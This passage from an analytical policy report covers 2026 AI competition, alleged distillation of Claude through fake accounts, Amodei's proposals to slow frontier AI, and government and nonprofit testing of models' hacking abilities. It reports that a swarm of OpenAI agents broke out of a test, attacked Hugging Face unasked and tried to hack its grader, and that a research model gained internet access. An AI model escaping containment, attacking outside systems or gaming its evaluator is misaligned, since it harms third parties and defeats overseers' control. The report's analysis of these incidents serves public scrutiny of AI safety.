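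CAISI also has a stake, since it is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology. When CAISI released the findings, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". But in July 2026 CAISI published results that do not suit the department, reporting that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 also held out longer against tailored attacks than other open-weight models did, though not as long as closed American ones. It still answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

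A Chinese developer had therefore fixed much of the hijacking problem within nine months. A ban on Chinese models based on the 2025 results would have kept out GLM-5.2. A security standard applied to models from any country would have excluded the weak DeepSeek models and admitted GLM-5.2. It would also have excluded an American open model with DeepSeek's faults.

### Training on a rival's answers

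Distillation means training one AI model on the output of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its model, Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the total |
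|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 21% |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly bought access through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. Anthropic said it had traced them through internet addresses, payment methods and account records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude write out its reasoning step by step and suggest how to answer political questions in ways Chinese censors would accept.

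Anthropic alone holds most of these records, so outsiders have to rely on its account, as Arizona's regulators relied on figures from Arizona Public Service. Anthropic said that industry partners had seen some of the same activity, which would support its account. None of the three developers had responded when TechInformed reported the allegations. DeepSeek, the company that had alarmed Washington most, accounted for about 1 per cent of the exchanges, so copying from Claude is a weak explanation for its progress.

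Anthropic presented the copying of its models as a matter of national security as well as a breach of its terms. It argued that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that Chinese companies could pass the resulting abilities to the military. It asked AI companies, cloud providers and policymakers to coordinate a response, and said that the copying strengthened the case for restricting China's access to advanced chips. The safeguards argument adds little when the copy is open-weight, because users could remove the safeguards anyway. The stronger argument is that distillation saves computing power, which Amodei says allows Chinese developers to come within a few months of the American frontier despite the chip controls. CAISI's estimates of how far Chinese models lag are consistent with this, but they do not show how much of the progress came from copying.

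*Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in an April memo, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, mainly Chinese ones, of exploiting American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions were possible.

Critics told Axios, in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), that distillation is a standard part of AI development. They also called Anthropic an awkward messenger, since it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. In 2025, OpenAI similarly warned of Chinese theft of intellectual property while asking for the right to train on other people's copyrighted work. This inconsistency damages the companies' moral standing more than their evidence, because a firm that once took books without permission can still be right that someone has used fake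 accounts to take its product.

The open letter's signatories defend learning from another model's output but would use targeted legal measures against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". Amodei agreed with this. The measures should target fraudulent access, because they would then apply equally to an American company that opened thousands of fake accounts. A ban on the resulting models would instead punish their users. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic also acted on its own in October, when it stopped customers from altering the record of a conversation, which makes Claude's reasoning harder to extract.

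### What a ban would be worth

American developers have a commercial reason to want fewer Chinese models in the market, though the price gap is smaller than people often assume. In 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. By April 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, its closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, it ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

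The range is wide because DeepSeek charges more than OpenAI for reading new text but much less for rereading text it has already processed. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. The table applies the listed prices to two invented tasks.

| Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a document once (reads 100,000 new tokens, writes 10,000) | $0.21 | $0.12 |
| Work through many steps (reads 50,000 new tokens, rereads 2 million, writes 20,000) | $0.19 | $0.28 |

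Chinese developers have begun to charge more as their models improve. Kimi K3 cost roughly $12 per million tokens, close to Anthropic's mid-priced models, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). In the same story, Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argued that American chief executives would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw a competitive threat. But they would also have a reason to lobby if they believed their own warnings, so the lobbying alone does not establish their motive.

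Nearly 200 American start-ups wrote to President Trump in July 2026 to oppose a broad ban on Chinese open-weight models. They warned that it would put hundreds of start-ups out of business and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). The start-ups had a financial interest in opposing the ban, and the signatories of the open-weights letter also had financial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft sells access to them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the first signatories sold a closed frontier model.

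OpenAI and Google signed a few days later, and their support is better evidence because a ban would have sent them customers. But both also publish open models, and they had little to lose by signing. The letter did not mention China, so OpenAI could sign it without withdrawing its 2025 request. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined. That alone does not show it wanted a ban, since Amodei had publicly called a ban protectionist and disputed specific claims in the letter.

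How much a ban would raise prices depends on the alternatives, as Salop and Scheffman found for any rule that burdens rivals. If the government banned Chinese open-weight models, American ones such as Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam would remain available, but some customers would have to settle for weaker models. CAISI judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. The three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese, according to a Reuters story reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

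Security rules have also hurt the American incumbents. In the summer of 2026 the White House and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a flaw was, and export controls took the company's two most advanced models offline for nearly three weeks. In August, senators wrote to the administration that its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" encouraged companies to adopt Chinese open-weight models (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Nobody can switch off a model that a customer has already downloaded, so the customer can rely on having it, but the security risk also persists.

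### Rules based on the country of origin

The U.S. government had imposed no general restriction on Chinese models by mid-November 2026. Officials had considered a trade blacklist, limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings. In July, Senator Tom Cotton proposed that the government ban its contractors from using Chinese models and support American open models.

| Measure | Who proposed or considered it | Does it cover American open models? | Danger it could reduce |
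|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in allied data centres | OpenAI, 2025 | No | Hidden manipulation |
| Ban on use by government contractors | Cotton, 2026 | No | Hidden manipulation in government work |
| Public disclosure of Chinese models | Trump administration, 2026 | No | Use by customers who object |
| Limits on selling chips to China | Anthropic, 2026 | No | Stronger models for the Chinese state |
| Action against large-scale distillation | Anthropic, 2026 | Yes, if it targets fraud by anyone | Unauthorised copying |
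| Tests before release | Anthropic, 2026 | Yes | Misuse of powerful models |

The contractor ban fits the danger it addresses fairly well, because a manipulated model could do the most harm in government work. Limits on chips are harder to judge, because any version would slow both a government that Amodei considers dangerous and companies that compete with Anthropic. The limits also reduce Nvidia's sales, so Nvidia's opposition should be discounted as much as Anthropic's support.

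A bill that Congress advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill would address the risk of hidden manipulation, but not the risk that people remove a model's safeguards, which is just as easy with American open models. It could increase the second risk if it made those models more popular.

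In November the Treasury and the White House discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to the Reuters story that ChinaTechNews reprinted. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, would be one target. It replied that it used only a few Chinese models and ran them through American providers that kept its data separate. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the plan and said that risks remained even with such arrangements.

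Disclosure costs much less than a ban and lets customers decide. But a notice that gives only the model's country of origin would be the same for a firm that sends messages to servers in China and a firm that runs a downloaded Chinese model in Virginia. Requiring companies to disclose where the model runs and who can see the data would tell customers much more about the privacy risk. The same requirement would work equally well for American models.

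## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI together

A ban on Chinese models would not limit how fast American developers could build, but in September 2026 the largest of them began to talk publicly about limiting their own speed. On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. According to Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis agreed within hours.

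An ordinary safety rule can protect incumbents by raising an entrant's costs. An agreement among the leading firms to slow down could hurt customers directly, because the firms would stop competing to offer better products. Its effect on entrants is less obvious, since they could catch up more easily if the leaders slowed down.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He feared that this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to control the results. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to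 attack it, and they also tried to hack the system that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The prediction is specific enough for testers to check by September 2027.

He did not propose to stop training models. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he believed an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

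His plan starts with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give outside testers, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of ongoing access employees have. The testers would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to this regardless of what its competitors did, and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same (Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

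Amodei also wanted frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". He acknowledged that some coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, mainly China.

Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. It outlined a US law that would require developers to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and govern the pace of frontier development more generally. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei had already proposed testing frontier models, arguing that AI was moving far faster than political institutions.

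*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted two passages from Amodei's sequel that bear on whether the law would protect Anthropic. Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they had complied with the law. A company seeking protection would instead ask for pre-emption of state law and immunity for anyone who complies. OpenAI asked the White House for pre-emption in 2025.

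### Standards, an exemption and a joint body

On 21 September OpenAI called for US-led international technical standards for frontier AI. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that critics thought both companies had designed their proposals partly to entrench themselves against smaller rivals. American leadership would also fit OpenAI's stated 2025 aim of expanding the market share of American AI abroad, though it is a natural choice anyway, since most frontier developers are American.

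Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a bill in July, two months before Amodei's essay. It would create a narrow exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that AI developers could share information about threats. If one company found that criminals had a new way to get past its filters, it could warn the others without fear of a lawsuit. The exemption would not cover an agreement to postpone training, which would limit what customers can buy.

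According to press reports, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also planned a standards body of their own.

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Who would write or apply the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Frontier companies, starting with Anthropic | Outside testers, checking each company's own commitments |
| Coordination within democracies | Frontier companies in democratic countries | The companies, with government support |
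| Agreement with China | The governments that sign it | Governments |
| Amodei's outline of a US law | Frontier developers | Congress, with states free to go further |
| OpenAI's technical standards | Frontier developers | An international process led by the United States |
| Banks–Schiff bill | Nobody, since it gives permission to share | Not applicable |
| Joint standards body | Its members, and perhaps their competitors in practice | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |

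The joint body raises the most concern about who writes the rules. In Hawaii, utilities and solar companies both took part in the inverter tests, so neither could easily design a test that suited only itself. A body whose only members were the three leading developers would have no such check. Even if its standards never became law, government agencies and large customers might refuse to buy from a developer that didn't meet them. A small company would then have to follow testing methods that its largest competitors had built around their own products.

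### What smaller developers would face

Amodei has repeatedly said that regulation should spare smaller companies not working at the frontier, as Lawfare noted in discussing his earlier writing. Whether a slowdown would spare them depends on where the law puts the boundary. Suppose a follower is six months behind the leaders and everyone normally improves at the same speed. The table shows what happens if an agreement halves the speed of some or all of them for a year, and the same speeds continue afterwards.

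| Who slows down | Leaders' progress in the year | Follower's progress in the year | Time the follower then needs to reach the leaders' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 months' worth | 12 months' worth | 6 months |
| Leaders only | 6 months' worth | 12 months' worth | None |
| Everyone | 6 months' worth | 6 months' worth | 12 months |

Leaders lose their whole advantage within a year if only they slow down, but they have the best product for twice as long if everyone does. Amodei's plan is aimed at frontier companies, so at first it resembles the row in which only the leaders slow down. But a follower that caught up would become a frontier company, and the speed limit would start to apply to it just as it became able to take the leaders' customers.

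The evaluators would cost a company the same regardless of its size, so they would burden the smallest developers most. A revenue threshold like the one in California's SB 53 would spare those developers, but it would also spare well-funded laboratories with nothing to sell yet.

Among the followers, Chinese developers have the most to gain from an American slowdown. CAISI estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models were four to eight months behind, and in November Amodei said the American lead was rarely more than six to twelve months. He therefore wanted to keep the controls on exporting advanced chips to China, and according to Mowshowitz, he asked Congress to pass three bills, called Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Slowing the followers along with the leaders moves the plan towards the last row of the table.

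The safety case for these controls is hard to separate from commercial protection. A slowdown that let China take the lead would not make anyone safer if Chinese developers were less careful, but controls that prevented this would also protect American companies' sales. Amodei presented the combination as an advantage in September, writing that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

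### The charge that the plan is a cartel

Frontier models are expensive to train, and competition forces companies to replace them quickly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company earns $500 million a month from its models before paying for training, and that each new model costs $3 billion to train. If it has to replace its model every six months, it earns $6 billion a year, spends $6 billion on two models and makes nothing. If all the leading companies agree to replace their models every nine months instead, it trains an average of 1.33 models a year for $4 billion and makes $2 billion. Companies could therefore profit from an agreement to slow down even if they never raised a price or shut out an entrant.

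The companies would lose this profit if customers could switch to a competitor outside the agreement. Salop and Scheffman found that the same condition applies to any strategy of raising rivals' costs. Chinese open-weight models could be such a competitor, which makes the export controls more valuable to the companies in the agreement and the critics' suspicion more reasonable.

Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), published in the liberal magazine Washington Monthly, called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and suggested how to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), published in the conservative Patriot Post, likewise told the companies to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended to "form a cartel".

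In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who studies politics and technology, was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The company had made a profit in two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public, citing a potential market of $30 trillion. Without assuming bad faith, Karpf concluded that the industry could not be left to police itself.

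Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also objected to Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have influence because the government can punish a bank severely, while evaluators invited by Anthropic have no such power. Amodei's November outline partly meets this objection by including embedded evaluators in a proposed law. Until Congress passes one, Karpf is right that the arrangement depends on the company's goodwill.

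Trent thought the word "frontier" served as a moat against competitors, and called the timing of the September essay "not subtle". Days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building these systems believed they could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anthropic had also published a report on criminals' misuse of its models. Trent saw all this as marketing. But a resignation in protest is bad publicity for a company that sells itself on safety, so the essay may equally have been a response to embarrassment or to the evidence that had alarmed Coxon.

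Some critics have their own interests. Mills also cites Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller AI developer that would benefit if its larger competitors' proposals failed. Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist and Palantir co-founder, has also made the capture charge. His criticism seems to go against his interests, because he has invested in Anthropic and would benefit from any protection it won. But he had already taken a side on AI rules by giving money to Leading the Future, the super PAC that targeted the sponsor of New York's safety law.

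### The consumers' lawsuit

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the consumers accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and want an injunction and damages of three times their losses. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

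The plaintiffs rely entirely on public statements and press reports. Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company's joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's remark as proof that the companies understood the legal risk, and Altman's as proof that they went ahead anyway.

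The companies' openness suggests they are sincere, even if it makes them easier to sue by leaving much more evidence than a secret cartel would. It is not a legal defence, because competitors can also restrain trade in public. The plaintiffs will still have to show that the companies made an agreement, since several executives may approve of the same idea without promising each other anything. Lehane's confirmation of joint work helps the plaintiffs more than the friendly replies to Amodei's essay do, but working together on safety tests would not prove an agreement about the speed of AI development.

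Safety is a weak defence for an agreement that limits competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its rule against competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would encourage cheap, dangerous work. The US Supreme Court rejected this justification because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception.

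Hanley and Rao's description of the exemption as a ruse is therefore more convincing for sharing information than for agreeing to delay models. US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that companies could normally share information about cyber threats legally, so developers can probably already do much of what the Banks–Schiff bill would allow. They almost certainly cannot agree to delay their models. Amodei was right that this would require government support, and a government that wanted a slowdown could set the limits itself instead of letting competitors negotiate them.

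### Alexander's reply

In October the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied to three cynical explanations of the warnings: that the companies want to advertise how powerful their products are, distract the public from present harms such as plagiarism, or achieve regulatory capture. He called all three clearly false. He pointed out that AI researchers with no ties to the companies are just as worried, but relied mostly on the history of the companies' current leaders.

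In October 2013 Amodei took part in a 62-page debate about how to prevent a superintelligent AI from destroying humanity. OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist yet, and he did not work in technology. In a 2017 interview, while working at OpenAI, he said he feared that developers would race one another and neglect safety, and hoped that they could cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who outlined a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. According to Hedley, Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

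This is good evidence that Amodei did not invent the danger to help Anthropic. The evidence also applies to part of his remedy, since the 2017 coalition closely resembles the coordination he proposed in 2026. In 2017, cooperation would have restrained his own employer, which had almost no sales to protect. The evidence is much weaker for OpenAI. In Hedley's account, Brockman resisted the idea because it would not help the company win, and by 2025 he was helping to fund opposition to state AI laws.

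Amodei's 2013 views on the danger of AI do not show that his current proposal is well designed. How much the proposal protects Anthropic depends on who counts as a frontier developer, how long a slowdown lasts and who sits on a standards body, and he chose these details while running a very valuable company. A sincere person in that position could easily prefer the version that keeps the company ahead, and might believe it was also the safest, because he trusts the company more than its rivals.

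Alexander also argued that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb" because the warnings hurt the companies that make them. The lawsuits support him. In November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued the leading developers in San Francisco to block further work on the most advanced models, and Claims Journal reported that the plaintiffs cited the companies' own warnings. The companies also face a lawsuit alleging that they agreed to slow down.

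But warnings and careful conduct also bring benefits. Amodei wrote in his November essay that many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the same practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and says that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, these benefits offset part of the burden of safety measures, which is good for safety but makes the measures weaker evidence of sacrifice.

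Alexander's evidence refutes the claim that the companies made up the danger. It is much weaker against the criticisms by Karpf and the consumers who sued, since both allow that Amodei may be sincere.

### What the companies gave up

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company needed time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from training and running models to safety projects.

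*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest competitor by three months, the delay could erase nearly half of that lead. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of its length. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the same project, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough.

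Both figures can be correct. The loss to Anthropic is evidence that it takes the danger seriously, while the two to three days measure how much safer the delay makes the world, apart from any benefit of better security for the model's weights. The safety effect is small because a company that stops alone falls behind, and its competitors produce the dangerous models at almost the same time. This supports Amodei's argument that companies need to slow down together.

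The evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew the original schedule. Only Anthropic can say whether it would otherwise have begun training in November, and whether it was short of computers or staff. Embedded evaluators could confirm its account if the company let them publish their findings.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Customers can see whether a new model goes on sale, so the release pause is easier to verify than the training delay. Better filters would also reduce Anthropic's risk of lawsuits and of another government order like the one that took two of its models offline that summer, so the pause was partly in its commercial interest.

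OpenAI's actions were costly too. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI released a successor in mid-November, so it probably lost weeks of sales at most. OpenAI says it also stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. That pause is weaker evidence of OpenAI's sincerity, because any competent company would stop to repair a containment failure, whether or not it feared a catastrophe.

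However, in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The company may have concluded that pausing alone achieves little, and the AI Futures Project's estimate would support that conclusion. But a promise constrains a company when keeping it becomes expensive, and Anthropic gave this one up while it was preparing to sell shares. It has no obligation to repeat the delay it chose in November.

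Karpf emphasized the planned share sale, arguing that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone it. Postponing the sale would not have slowed any model directly, but it would have left Anthropic with less money for the next one. Selling shares also brings in investors who expect growth, which will make future delays harder to justify. But a company interested only in its share price would probably not have risked announcing a delay and a release pause shortly before selling shares to the public.

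On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers objected that the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited the dropped commitment. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of which objection is correct. But the safety researchers' signatures fit badly with a simple story of bootleggers and Baptists, in which they would be the Baptists and Anthropic would profit from their support.

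## Independent evidence on the risks AI developers describe

The resignations and delays of autumn 2026 are good evidence of what people inside the AI companies believe, but only indirect evidence of what the companies' models can do. In Hawaii, a government laboratory settled much of the argument over voltage spikes by using a published method to test inverters that anyone could buy. Outsiders can't buy an unreleased AI model or turn off the filters on a closed one, so they can test these models fully only if the developer lets them.

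### Who tests the models

The closest counterpart to the Hawaii laboratory is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI tests models before and after release and that developers use its findings to strengthen their safeguards.

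British taxpayers fund AISI, and it publishes numerical results under its own name. But no British law requires developers to provide their models, so a company that disliked one result could withhold its next model. AISI therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. This incentive probably matters less for hacking tests than for others, because a company may not mind if the public learns that its model is very capable.

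CAISI, its American counterpart, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI gets access to their models before public release, often with the safeguards reduced or removed. By the time of the announcement, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the developers have not released.

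CAISI is small for this job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the British budget at almost six times CAISI's and the British staff at more than three times the size. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. A company that had invented the dangers would be unlikely to want a better-equipped tester, but OpenAI also asked California in 2025 to accept federal testing in place of the state's own rules, so a stronger CAISI could reduce the work it has to do to comply with state rules.

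METR, a nonprofit in California, relies on donations and does not charge developers for its evaluations, although they give it free access to their models. It is best known for estimating the longest task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR often sees confidential information, which can limit what it publishes. When it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. Readers cannot tell whether this review changed anything important.

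| Tester | Who pays | Access | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | British taxpayers | Models before and after release, some with filters off | Results on American and Chinese models |
| CAISI | US taxpayers | Models before release, often with safeguards reduced | In 2026, assessments of Chinese models |
| METR | Donors | Whatever each developer agrees to | Reports, sometimes after the developer's approval |

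The companies and the testers also draw on the same small group of people, because testers need staff who understand frontier models and few people learn that outside a frontier company. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the nonprofit from which METR later split off, then led safety work at the US institute that became CAISI. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026. The White House removed him four days later, a decision Transformer attributed partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic.

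### American test results stay private

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI that directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order.

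Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again. In his letter, he notes that the NSA's director decides when to share the classified results with developers and researchers (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

CAISI had not entirely stopped publishing its research, although the Associated Press reported in November that it had. A list of publications kept by NIST includes assessments of three Chinese models released between June and August: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Every model assessment on the list for 2026 is of a Chinese model, and American models appear only for comparison. The US government therefore publishes the faults it finds in the incumbents' Chinese competitors but little about the incumbents' own. There is a security reason for this, since a detailed public account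 of what American models can attack might help criminals. But Congress and the public cannot check American companies' warnings against the government's unpublished results.

The classified tests are no easier to follow. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 3 August that a White House official gave no immediate details of how the government would measure hacking ability or report the results. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from CAISI (by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) would move to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that this could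 lead the centre to soften its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The decision matters to developers because the government asks participating developers to hand over covered models for up to 30 days before their first outside partners receive them. The federation wants federally funded research centres to act as independent assessors because their contracts restrict outside work and they do not depend on developers' money.

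The National Renewable Energy Laboratory, which tested Hawaii's inverters, is one of these centres. It is a promising precedent, but a solar company paid half the cost of those tests, so the restriction on outside work does not rule out industry funding. The results were trustworthy because the method was public, which is not the case for a classified test.

### Outside tests of hacking claims

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release, letting only a limited group of companies and organisations use it to find security flaws. Claiming that a model is too powerful to sell also advertises it. Most outsiders could not test this claim because they had no access to the model, but AISI could.

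The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded on 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The other is The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step break-in that AISI and CAISI later used to test Kimi K3. AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

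A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. That rise could be luck, because a model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would produce each score about one time in six. But the newer version also solved a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model had solved it before, which makes a real improvement more likely.

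In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, which is 2.8-fold growth in a year. By February 2026, it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth in a year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* (2026) reported that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. AISI did not know whether the latest results were a new trend or a single jump.

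These tests confirmed that Mythos had the ability Anthropic described, but they could not establish whether it was too dangerous to release. The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. Southern California Edison's tests of inverters with no appliances attached had the same limitation, since they measured a worst case. However, AISI's tests may have understated Mythos's ability, because AISI capped the amount of computing in each attempt and Mythos was still improving when it reached the cap.

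UK AISI and CAISI reported in July that four publicly available closed models had solved The Last Ones, with the best two succeeding in six and seven of ten attempts. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot easily do. Withholding Mythos was a stricter version of the same protection if those safeguards work. If they don't, criminals had access to a similar ability within about three and a half months of Anthropic's announcement.

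Testers have also rated models below their developers' claims. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, while its developer had claimed two. Kimi K3, released amid headlines about frontier-level results, scored 32 per cent on a public test of writing attacks on software, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. Developers gain from overstating a model's ability, and they can also gain from overstating its danger if customers take "dangerous" to mean "powerful", so claims of danger need checking as much as claims of ability.

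### Agents that attacked real targets

Amodei's case for slowing down relied partly on OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face without being told to. According to Rozen, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed by early August that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Admissions like these are fairly reliable because they expose the companies to lawsuits.

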